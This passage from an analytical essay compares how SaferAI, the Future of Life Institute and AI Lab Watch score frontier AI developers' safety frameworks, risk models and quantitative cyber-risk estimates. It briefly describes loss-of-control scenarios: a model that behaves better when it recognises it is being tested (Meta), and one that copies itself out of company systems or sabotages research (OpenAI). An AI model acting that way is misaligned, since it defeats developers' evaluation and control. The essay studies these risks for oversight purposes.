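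This answers the objection about capture-the-flag, because Meta uses the easy challenges only to decide whether to run the realistic test, which closely resembles the scenario. Meta also tests whether a model can automate any step that threat modeling has identified as a bottleneck for attackers. Of these companies, Meta now has the clearest published link from a cyberattack scenario to a test and a threshold. It still doesn't explain the 75%, or how large a financial loss has to be to count as significant.

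Because the scenarios are public, outsiders can also apply them to other companies' models. In Meta's second cyber scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find, and does so at far lower cost. Anthropic's Mythos did something very similar, and FLI reports that some runs cost under $50. Such a model would almost certainly count as high risk under Meta's rules, but Anthropic's own scaling policy doesn't cover cyberattacks.

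Meta's third cyber scenario is large-scale fraud, which resembles the example of the five-person gang. Meta names moving the money as a manual bottleneck that AI could remove. It plans to look for the largest bottlenecks in current fraud, test whether a model removes them, and set thresholds accordingly. This is the right method, but Meta hasn't published any of the resulting tests or thresholds.

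The biological and chemical part is weaker. Meta distinguishes small groups with little skill from well-funded experts, which is helpful because they need different kinds of assistance. But the enabling capabilities are mostly broad, such as PhD-level knowledge of a relevant field, and a test of general knowledge would have the same flaw as the phishing quiz. Meta gives no capability threshold either. It says it leaves out the detailed steps of all its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. That is a good reason in this field, but Meta could still have outsiders check the steps in private.

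Meta gives illustrative numbers for its biological safeguards. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. When SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks, no company had specified anything that measurable. Whether 40% is enough depends on the scenario, because a person who needs one answer can try several tricks until one works, while a person who needs fifty correct answers in a row and can't tell the good ones from the bad may fail. Meta doesn't say which scenario it assumes.

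Meta's risk models for loss of control focus on two failures that many paths to catastrophe would share: developers can no longer evaluate a system before releasing it, or can no longer monitor it in use. In one scenario, a model recognizes when someone is testing it and behaves better than usual. Meta deliberately doesn't try to predict what an uncontrolled system would do, and assumes that serious harm would follow sooner or later. The company therefore can't estimate severity, but it can test for these failures now, which it probably couldn't do with a list of imagined disasters.

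### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

None of these documents gives a probability for any scenario. SaferAI has criticized this since its first ratings, when *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* listed the lack of even semi-quantitative risk assessment among the main deficiencies in OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies. The companies could reply that nobody knows how to quantify these risks.

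SaferAI has since built nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Three of the researchers behind the ratings took part. Murray and colleagues argue that companies testing only for capabilities don't measure risk itself, so they can't know how much their safeguards reduce it.

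Each model covers one kind of attack, such as ransomware from attackers of medium skill, and has the same basic form as the fraud example:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these four factors for a world with little or no AI, using intelligence on past attacks, case studies and an expert reviewer for each risk model. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, to break the chance of success into steps. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine risk models, nine security experts answered in a two-round Delphi survey. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates at a larger scale, and one human expert checked those estimates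 for implausible values.

The experts gave ranges instead of single numbers. A computer then drew a random value from each range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to get a distribution of total damage.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The increase was much larger for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase. A company that tested only whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed would therefore miss part of the risk, because AI can also increase the number of attacks, the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

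One objection is that such numbers look far more exact than they are. Ziosi and colleagues write that advanced AI is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus, and Meta notes in its framework that experts disagree considerably about how AI abilities will develop. The results of Murray and colleagues partly support the objection. Their experts differed widely in how confident they were, and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable systems, which thresholds are meant to cover.

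Errors also compound quickly. In the fraud example, suppose the number of extra payments and the size of each could both be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the estimate of $1.8 million in extra losses becomes a range of roughly $380,000 to $8.5 million. The developer's risk tolerance of $1 million lies inside that range, so the developer couldn't say whether its system was acceptable.

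Murray and colleagues publish the uncertainty along with their estimates and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Their aim, as with the early estimates of reactor accidents, is to show experts where they disagree. Publishing the ranges is a good answer to the charge of false precision as long as readers look at them, but it works less well for the experts simulated by language models. The models gave narrower ranges than the human experts, especially for more capable AI, and usually predicted a smaller increase in risk. Nobody knows yet which estimates are right, but the simulated ones deserve suspicion because their ranges narrow where the human experts' ranges widen.

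The researchers used language models because human panels are slow, and critics often say that quantitative risk assessment takes too much work to do at scale. Linking benchmark scores to risk also saves work, since a developer can reuse the link for each new model. But the link stops being useful once models solve all the tasks, and the experts then have to start again with harder ones.

Some conclusions don't need precise dollar figures. A developer can estimate whether AI would let the fraud gang steal ten times as much without knowing whether the average payment is $20,000 or $80,000, because the payment size cancels out. It can also compare the steps of an attack to see where AI helps most. Murray and colleagues found that AI helped most with three of the fourteen kinds of attacker activity in the MITRE catalog (gaining a first foothold, running malicious code and causing the final damage),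 although the amount varied a lot within each. They present these comparisons as the more interesting part of their results. A developer could use them to choose tests even if it had no confidence in the dollar figures.

It therefore seems fair for SaferAI to mark companies down for publishing no estimates at all, since even rough ranges with reasons would help others find the mistakes. SaferAI's own researchers advise against calculating thresholds from such estimates now, so it would be unfair to expect companies to do so. For now, a company can derive a threshold from a scenario without probabilities, as Meta does when it asks whether a model can get through a defended network without setting off an alarm.

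## Why have scores moved since 2024, and why do raters disagree?

SaferAI's overall scores have barely changed since July 2025, but the risk modeling scores that feed into them have changed by up to 30 points. A score can change because a company rewrites its framework, or because a rater changes its method or scores the same text differently. xAI's risk modeling score rose after xAI wrote a new framework, while Meta's and OpenAI's fell even though their frameworks stayed the same.

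### The scores by edition

SaferAI's first scores, from October 2024, can't be compared with the later ones because the scale, the criteria and the evidence all changed. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) described Meta's move from 14% to 22% by July 2025 as an improvement. Meta had published a framework in the meantime, on 3 February 2025 according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), but nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the framework rather than the new method.

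Google DeepMind's score fell over the same period. Campos explained that the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. SaferAI counted research in 2024 but not in 2025, so the score could have fallen even if Google DeepMind had changed nothing.

The next two sets of scores use the same scale:

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, March 2026 | Risk modeling, July 2025 | Risk modeling, March 2026 | Framework in between |
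|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 41% | 29% | Probably unchanged |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 36% | 18% | Unchanged |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 69% | 41% | Unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 25% | 13% | New version, September 2025 |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 1% | 31% | New version, August 2025 |

The July risk modeling scores come from the sheet that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its panel. The sheet doesn't name SaferAI, but its criteria and weights match those in SaferAI's paper.

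Every company except xAI lost between 12 and 28 points on risk modeling. This hardly shows in the overall scores, because risk modeling makes up only a tenth of the total and the companies gained points elsewhere. OpenAI's score for known risks, for example, rose from 30% to 63%.

FLI's grades have a different history. The numbers in this table are on its scale from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk Assessment, July 2025 | Risk Assessment, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
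|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C- | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- | D |

In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic got a C+ for Risk Assessment and a D+ for Safety Frameworks, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Google DeepMind got a C and a D-. Both companies' framework grades have since risen, Anthropic's to a C in July 2025 and a B- in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's to a C.

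These grades aren't strictly comparable either. The panel saw percentages for the frameworks in July 2025 and has seen descriptions since. In Risk Assessment, FLI grades the tests of a company's current flagship model, so the model changes with nearly every edition. Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ to B in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in December 2025, and fell back to C+ in July 2026. Its testing may not have kept up with its newer model's capabilities, but so few people grade each domain that one or two stricter panelists could also have caused the drop.

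OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026, but its score fell by only 0.03. xAI's score fell much more, from 1.17 to 0.65, but testing probably had little to do with it. Between July 2025 and July 2026, xAI's Risk Assessment grade rose from F to D-, while its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to F. For the 2026 edition, FLI had added indicators on safety incidents and military use to Current Harms.

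### Meta's fall and xAI's rise

The following scores, first July 2025 and then March 2026, show where the changes in risk modeling came from.

| Criterion | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk models used and published | 90% → 50% | 75% → 25% | 0% → 50% |
| Method precisely defined | 75% → 50% | 10% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Red-teaming results used | 10% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Severe and probable risks prioritized | 25% → 25% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% |
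| Third-party validation | 50% → 25% | 10% → 25% | 0% → 50% |

More than half of Meta's fall comes from the criterion on using and publishing risk models. In their scoring notes, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Meta clearly does risk modeling for every domain it covers and that it publishes its scenarios. For a higher score, they want to see the causal pathways broken into steps, the method, the experts involved, and the risk models Meta decided not to prioritize.

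These are good reasons for a score of 50%. But the same things were missing in July 2025, when the text scored 90%. The notes don't explain why Meta's score fell, and the wording of the criterion hadn't changed.

The scorers probably became stricter about what counts as a published risk model. On this criterion, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores each fell from 50% to 25%, and OpenAI's fell by 50 points. Stelling and colleagues write that when a company updated its framework during the assessment, they rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency. Meta's scenarios may have looked less complete next to xAI's five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, because Meta deliberately left out most of the steps.

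If this is what happened, the lower score is more accurate. On SaferAI's scale, 90% means comprehensive detail, which seems inconsistent with Meta's statement in its framework that it is withholding detail. Meta ranked first of the five on risk modeling both times, so the change affects how good its work looks but not its rank.

The drop may also have happened within weeks instead of over eight months. SaferAI's overall score is the average of four dimension scores, and Meta's overall score was 22% in July 2025. In the sheets that FLI's panel used that month, Meta scored 33% for risk identification, 36% for risk analysis and evaluation and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), 15% for governance. To average 22%, Meta would have needed about 4% for risk treatment, but SaferAI's paper gives the same framework 20%.

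A simpler explanation is that the sheets contained draft scores, which SaferAI revised before publishing its own edition. An appendix to the paper supports this. Some of its totals are a point higher than those in the main results, and its totals for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta match those SaferAI published in July 2025 (35%, 33% and 22%). FLI's panel may therefore have seen a risk modeling score for Meta that SaferAI no longer used when the panel graded the company.

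**xAI's rise** has a clearer cause. When SaferAI published its July edition, xAI had only a draft framework from February 2025. xAI published the final version in August. The whole rise comes from two criteria that both went from 0% to 50%. Using and publishing risk models added 20 points, and outside validation added 10. The August framework includes the list of five critical steps, which xAI drew up with outside experts, and that would explain both increases.

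xAI still gets nothing for defining its method. A company can therefore gain 30 points on risk modeling by publishing one list of steps for one area of risk and asking experts about it. Meta and xAI now have the same 50% for using and publishing risk models, although Meta describes scenarios for every domain without the steps, and xAI gives the steps for a single domain. Readers who care most about whether a developer has considered all its risks would put Meta well ahead on this criterion, while those who want something specific enough to test might prefer xAI's list.

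### When the criteria themselves changed

Several criteria in risk analysis and evaluation became harder to meet after July 2025, although Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed over time so that others can track each company's progress. In July 2025, a company had to define its thresholds and its risk tolerance for "most" risks, whereas the paper requires this for "all" risks.

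This makes it harder to tell how much a company's own changes lowered its score. Google DeepMind's score for defining capability thresholds in words was 90% in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 sheet and is 25% in the paper. In between, the company replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0, and SaferAI attributes the lower score to vaguer definitions. One threshold in version 2.0, for example, was a model that could substantially speed up AI research, such as by a factor of two, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" for the comparison and doesn't give a factor.

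But OpenAI and Anthropic both fell from 90% to 50% on the same criterion, though OpenAI hadn't changed its framework and Anthropic probably hadn't either. If the stricter criterion also lowered Google DeepMind's score by 40 points, then rewriting its framework lowered it by about 25 more. This estimate is rough, since the stricter wording could affect each framework differently, but it is better than attributing the whole 65-point drop to the company's rewrite.

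The same check casts doubt on one of SaferAI's explanations for xAI's lower scores. xAI's score for escalation procedures, meaning what the company does in an emergency, fell from 75% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this and other drops to xAI making its promises vaguer, but Anthropic's escalation score fell by the same amount.

xAI's score for risk tolerance fell even further, from 57% to 13%. Its 50% for stating the tolerance fully in numbers became 0%, which is every company's score on that criterion in the paper. xAI still gives a severity, but Stelling and colleagues credit no company with combining severity and probability. Either xAI dropped a probability from its draft or the scorers had been too generous in July.

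### Commitments that became weaker

The wording of the frameworks has changed, even where the effect on scores is unclear. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new frameworks of xAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that published new versions during most of the study.

In its February draft, xAI promised to have outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version in August, it wrote only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it may do so, and dropped some of the draft's capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The timing may lead people to suspect that xAI removed thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them, but it doesn't prove this.

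xAI's August revision thus made its risk modeling more specific and its promises weaker. The gain in risk modeling was worth about three points of its overall score, yet the overall score fell by two. A reader who looked only at the total would see a small decline and miss both changes.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases through red teaming and revisions to its threat models. In version 3.0, it said it "may" update them if monitoring after release shows a need to. This change matters for risk modeling because the old wording specified when the company would act on a changed threat model. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how little risk its models add beyond those competitors already offer.

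SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for monitoring safeguards because of these changes, but at 75% it is still the highest among the twelve companies. So a company can weaken a commitment and still outscore competitors whose commitments were already weaker.

Stelling and colleagues criticize xAI and Google DeepMind more for not publishing their reasons for these changes than for the changes themselves. They contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it removed, in version 3 of its policy, its unilateral commitment to pause.

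The Future of Life Institute's strongest objection is about pausing. In the July 2026 edition, it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries all stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

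The grades hardly reflect any of this. Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade was higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. The panel may have felt that a more detailed framework outweighed the lost pledge.

A commitment to pause doesn't count for much in SaferAI's total either. The criterion makes up 3.25% of the overall score (a fifth of a part that makes up 65% of one dimension). Anthropic scored 50% on it under its old policy. If SaferAI gave the new policy 0% and changed nothing else, Anthropic would lose 1.6 of its 34 points. This looks like a flaw in how the total is calculated, because a commitment to pause is arguably the most important part of a safety framework. SaferAI could fix it by capping the total score of any company that hasn't firmly committed to pause.

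Scores on this criterion also changed when the text did not. Meta fell from 90% to 50%, and OpenAI rose from 25% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues say they marked Meta down because its rule applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If another company's model could already do the same thing, Meta could argue that it didn't need to stop. But the rule had the same limitation when Meta scored 90%.

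### Is Google DeepMind ahead of Meta?

SaferAI's paper gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. FLI also rates Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues argue that these ratings complement each other because they measure different things.

AI Lab Watch measured something different. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* explains that Stein-Perlman collected actions companies could take to improve safety and evaluated the companies on them. He wrote on the site that he worried about powerful AI systems causing an existential catastrophe, and he weighted the criteria by how important he thought they were. He used any public information about what a company was doing, so a company could score well with a sparse framework or badly with a detailed one.

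In his planning category, for example, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored whether a company had plans in case dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety turns out to be hard, including plans for using its AI systems to make the world safer. In a July 2025 copy of the site, he gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14%, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0%. For security, he scored whether companies were preparing to protect their models even from the most capable state attackers, and no company got more than 5%. SaferAI also scores security, but against whatever capability thresholds a company has set.

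Planning alone can't explain the 15-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta unless it made up more than half of the total, so Google DeepMind must have done better in other categories too. Meta's frequent open releases may have contributed, since an early objection was that the site seemed to penalize companies for letting people download their models.

The conflict over the ranking is also smaller than it looks, because SaferAI scores Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally. In the paper's main results, the four dimension scores average 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind. If SaferAI had placed Meta one step lower on using and publishing risk models, Meta would have lost a point and fallen behind. Meta leads by about two points in the appendix instead of about one, because the scores for risk analysis and evaluation are different there (30% instead of 27% for Meta, and 18% instead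 of 21% for Google DeepMind). These differences between the tables are larger than Meta's lead in the main results, so that lead isn't evidence that Meta's framework is better.

FLI's gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is smaller on the kind of evidence SaferAI scores. In July 2026, Google DeepMind was 0.69 ahead of Meta overall and three grade steps ahead in Risk Assessment, which covers actual tests. In Safety Frameworks, the domain closest to what SaferAI scores, it was one step ahead, with a C to Meta's C-. FLI's reviewers also praised Meta's threat modeling, where SaferAI ranks Meta first. The comparison is imperfect because both companies had updated their frameworks after SaferAI scored them, but it fits the view that the raters mostly disagree about which evidence to count.

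SaferAI in March 2026 and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in July 2026 ranked the five companies the same way in nine of ten pairs, disagreeing only on Meta and Google DeepMind. A year earlier, the overall scores in FLI's summer edition disagreed with SaferAI's on two pairs, because FLI also ranked xAI ahead of Meta. Some of this agreement is expected because FLI draws on SaferAI's evidence.

Stelling and colleagues are therefore largely right about Meta and Google DeepMind. Their explanation works less well for xAI's thresholds, where FLI and SaferAI read the same August 2025 framework and asked nearly the same question. FLI credits xAI with numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. SaferAI gives xAI 10% for quantitative capability thresholds, and gives no company more than 10% for quantitative limits on how well safeguards against misuse must work.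 SaferAI's scorers may have felt that xAI's numbers fit neither criterion, since xAI ties them to no particular scenario or safeguard. That reading is defensible, but the two raters still disagree about whether xAI has set the kind of thresholds they asked about, and a difference in scope can't explain that.

Overall scores can also complement each other only up to a point, because each rater has already decided for the reader how much weight to give written commitments, tests and plans. Someone deciding whether to work at Meta or Google DeepMind might ask which takes safety more seriously, and the answer depends on those weights. Scores for separate topics don't have this problem. A reader can consistently believe that Meta describes its threat scenarios better and that Google DeepMind has thought more about what to do if dangerous capabilities arrive soon.

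### Do the scorers agree with each other?

No rater appears to have published a measure of how often its own scorers agree. Stelling and colleagues don't report how many disagreements their reviewers had to settle. AI Lab Watch's scores were largely one person's judgment, so there was no second set to compare them with.

The two rounds of SaferAI scores offer a rough substitute, because SaferAI scored some of the same text twice. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks hadn't changed between rounds, and seven risk identification criteria are comparable across both, which gives fourteen pairs of scores. The score stayed the same in four pairs, moved by one step on SaferAI's scale in seven, and moved by two steps in three. The average change was 18 points.

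The difference of 18 points per criterion probably overstates how much two careful scorers would disagree today. The July scores may have been drafts, and some of the changes look like a deliberate move to a stricter standard, which wouldn't affect the order of companies much. Still, 18 points is large compared with the 12-point gap between Meta and Anthropic on risk modeling. The overall scores are steadier because they combine 65 criteria, so errors in different directions partly cancel out. Risk modeling has only five criteria, and two of them make up more than two thirds of the score.

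SaferAI could measure rater disagreement without repeating the whole study. Two people could independently score three of the twelve frameworks, which would take 195 extra scores. SaferAI could report how often they chose the same value and how often they were more than one step apart. Readers would then know whether rater disagreement alone could explain a ten-point difference between companies.

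A C from FLI for Safety Frameworks could mean that every panelist gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. FLI already has the individual grades, and it could publish the highest and lowest in each domain without revealing who gave them.

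## How have developers responded to the ratings?

Developers have said little in public about the ratings, and none of the statements they gave reporters mentions risk models. No company seems to have said that a rating led it to change its safety framework. Some frameworks improved after the first ratings came out, but new laws and more capable models arrived in the same period, so the ratings may not be the cause.

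### Statements to the press

When SaferAI and FLI published ratings in July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true of SaferAI's rating, but SaferAI leaves out the other efforts on purpose. To rebut the rating, Google DeepMind would have to explain why those efforts make standing commitments less necessary. The objection is weaker against FLI, whose panel sees much more than the company's framework.

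The statement also did not address a complaint from SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, who had called it an "egregious failure" that Google DeepMind released its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind replied that its framework has specific protocols for identifying severe risks before they appear, according to Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*. Of the replies to ratings, this one comes closest to the subject of risk identification, but it doesn't answer the raters' objection that the framework never specifies a method for risk modeling. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in safety research, tests its models rigorously and shares its frameworks to help raise industry standards. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated response, as Kachwala (2025), in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global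 standards, study shows*, reported for Reuters.

Mistral, the only company quoted in Axios' report on the July 2026 index, said its approach to open models deserved a better rating. It also said that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, and that open models under independent scrutiny are the check on this. Outsiders can study a downloadable model closely, but they can't learn from it which harms Mistral considered before the release or what test result would have made Mistral withhold the model.

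| Ratings | Companies that replied to reporters | Companies that did not reply | Companies that answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | None reported | None reported | No FLI survey |
| FLI, December 2024 | None | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Fewer than five |
| SaferAI and FLI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind | Anthropic (at first) | Fewer than five, including xAI |
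| FLI, December 2025 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI (apparently automated) | Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| FLI, July 2026 | Mistral | None reported | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

In December 2024, TIME also tried to contact Zhipu, now Z.ai, but couldn't reach it.

Little can be inferred from developers' silence. Anthropic did not answer reporters' questions about three sets of ratings, at least initially, but it did answer FLI's last two surveys.

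### Who answers FLI's survey?

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said companies showed little interest in its survey at first. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reported that by December 2025, five of the eight companies in the index had answered it, all except Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), presented this as a first. xAI had already answered in July, so the novelty must have been that as many as five took part.

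Tegmark told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that Meta was the only American company that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in December. Meta answered in 2026, but xAI stopped answering, and the institute gives no reason why. Mistral, which had been added to the index, didn't answer either, so participation went from five of eight companies to five of nine.

Tegmark takes participation as a sign that companies care. Answering FLI is also one of its indicators, so even a company that doesn't care has a small incentive to do it. The same company may also treat two raters differently. In December 2025, Stanford published an index of how open developers are about their models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Meta submitted a report, but Stanford's team had to write the reports on Anthropic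 and xAI itself. That month, Anthropic and xAI had answered FLI, but Meta had not. Whether a company responds to one rater is therefore a poor measure of how seriously it takes outside evaluation.

### What the 2026 answers add on risk models

FLI's 2026 survey has no question about how a company chose which risks to cover or built its threat models. A few answers to other questions still provide information that isn't in the frameworks, and the two most informative are from OpenAI.

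FLI asked whether companies had trained their current model to excel at dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents, to see how capable it could become. OpenAI said it hadn't done this for GPT-5.5. It had tested versions that don't refuse requests, which it considers an appropriate way to assess misuse when people can use a model only through OpenAI's platform. It did train gpt-oss, which anyone can download, on biological and cyber tasks.

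Here OpenAI clearly derived a test from a risk model. People who download a model can retrain it, so OpenAI tested what they could achieve that way. It assumed that users of the hosted model can at most get around its refusals. But a thief who copied GPT-5.5 could retrain it too, so OpenAI's argument depends on how well it protects the model, which the answer doesn't discuss.

OpenAI's other useful answer concerns models that its own staff use before release. OpenAI wrote that once a model is highly capable at cyberattacks, using it inside the company becomes risky even if nobody misuses it. If the model could also work independently for long periods and tended to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research, it could plausibly succeed at either. This is a short risk scenario in which the AI system itself is the attacker and must have all three traits. OpenAI's framework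 treats long-range autonomy only as a subject for research, but the scenario gives a reason to test for it together with cyber skills.

But OpenAI also told FLI that outside safety tests of its current model ended only after many of its teams had begun using it. Those tests came too late to address a risk scenario that takes place inside the company. FLI now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins.

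Meta named four outside organizations (Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design) that worked with it on biological security, including "workflows for threat modeling". Meta's framework is vague about who builds its risk models, and this answer provides some evidence. Meta didn't say which of the four worked on threat modeling, or whether they could criticize the results or only helped to produce them. SaferAI's criterion on third-party validation requires independent review, so the answer might not raise Meta's score much even if Meta added it to the framework.

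Google DeepMind answered that outside testers, including Apollo Research, had examined Gemini 3.1 Pro for all four of the broad risks in its framework. It did not explain how the testers chose their tests.

FLI also asked how far each company had put its framework into practice. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. FLI asked companies to list the missing parts, but Anthropic and Meta didn't, so risk modeling could be among them. The published table may contain other errors, since one answer in OpenAI's column, about changes to a model after testing, discusses Gemini 3.1 Pro and is plainly Google DeepMind's.

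### Have the ratings changed any frameworks?

The raters hope developers will respond to their ratings. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Stelling and colleagues cite four works as evidence that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, but they don't describe how those studies measured a response or which industries they covered.

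Even good evidence about ratings in another industry might not apply to AI developers. A restaurant that displays a bad hygiene grade can lose customers the same evening. Few people choose a chatbot by its developer's risk models, so the pressure on developers to respond to ratings would have to come from employees, investors or governments.

In October 2024, SaferAI rated Meta's and xAI's risk management "very weak" or worse, and Campos told Chow he hoped xAI would publish something within six months. Four months later, each company published its first framework or a draft of one. The ratings may not have prompted this, because both companies had already promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. Seven companies that SaferAI hadn't rated also wrote frameworks, and Mistral still has none despite a "very weak" rating, so a bad rating was neither necessary nor sufficient for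 a company to write one.

Meta's 2026 framework is a more likely example of a response to the ratings. As Davies reported, FLI's reviewers advised Meta in December 2025 to clarify its methods and share more about its evaluations. Meta did some of both in its April 2026 revision, and its main additions, such as loss of control and example thresholds, are the kind that SaferAI's criteria reward. In July 2026, FLI credited Meta with giving more detail on risk identification and threat modeling.

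Still, several other explanations fit at least as well:

- **The law.** FLI itself links the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in Europe and the United States. The European code requires companies to consider loss of control, and California's act requires them to describe their thresholds.
- **More capable models.** Meta released the framework with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. A company needs harder tests once its models can pass the easy ones.
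- **New people.** In 2025, Meta reorganized its language model work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, which now has its own team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment. A new team might both rewrite the framework and decide to answer FLI's survey.

The content of the changes doesn't show whether the ratings caused them, because the raters' criteria and the law have much in common. Meta added loss of control but not manipulation, for instance, though SaferAI's criteria and the European code both include manipulation. The best evidence that the ratings had an effect would be a change that only the raters had asked for, such as publishing the risk models a company decided not to prioritize, which Meta hasn't done.

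Other companies moved away from what the raters wanted. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect them against insiders, which Campos called "very bad process". Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks within about two months of SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, and both weakened some promises. xAI's new list of steps toward a biological or chemical weapon improved its risk modeling score, but a month seems too short to develop such a list with outside experts in response to a rating. In December, reviewers faulted xAI for lacking clear triggers for its safeguards. Seven months later, FLI found that xAI still had no procedure connecting its thresholds to model release decisions.

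By June 2026, after two rounds of SaferAI scores and two editions of FLI's AI Safety Index, OpenAI hadn't changed its April 2025 framework. This is some evidence that public grades don't put much pressure on companies.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey is already affecting companies' internal discussions. He may be right, since he talks to people at these companies, but he also has an interest in saying so. The improvement he mentioned to Kulp was that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. In the 2026 survey, Anthropic linked to a public policy on reporting breaches of its scaling policy, though it keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal. An effect on whistleblowing policies is more plausible than one on risk models, because FLI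 devotes nearly half its survey to whistleblowing and a company can quickly publish an existing policy.

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is the only documented case of a rater shaping one. Because SaferAI advised G42 directly, the case isn't evidence that public scores influence frameworks.

My overall view would be different if companies gave reasons for their revisions.

### Could companies write to the rubric?

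If ratings start to influence companies, the companies may improve their documents more than their risk models. FLI's summer 2025 report lists ways for each company to "improve future scores with relatively modest effort". Companies could also use SaferAI's published suggestions to raise their scores with modest effort, since its scorers don't judge how good a described process is.

Suppose a developer has no risk models and adds three passages to its framework. It describes in detail how it will use event trees, promises to revise its risk models after surprising test results, and names independent experts who will review them. If SaferAI gave these passages 75%, 75% and 50%, the developer's risk modeling score would rise from zero to:

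0.4 × (0.70 × 75 + 0.15 × 75) + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 36%

That is more than xAI's 31%, and the developer wouldn't yet have written a scenario or changed a test.

So far, companies don't seem to be adding commitments just to raise their scores. SaferAI gave no framework more than 10% on its criterion for updating risk models with red-teaming results, though a firm commitment of a few sentences would probably have earned more. xAI and Google DeepMind both left out such a commitment when they revised their frameworks in 2025. One reason may be that the criterion is worth only 0.6% of the overall score.

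California's fines also make it riskier for developers to make promises they don't keep, since a developer that promised an outside review and never arranged one could be in breach of its own framework.

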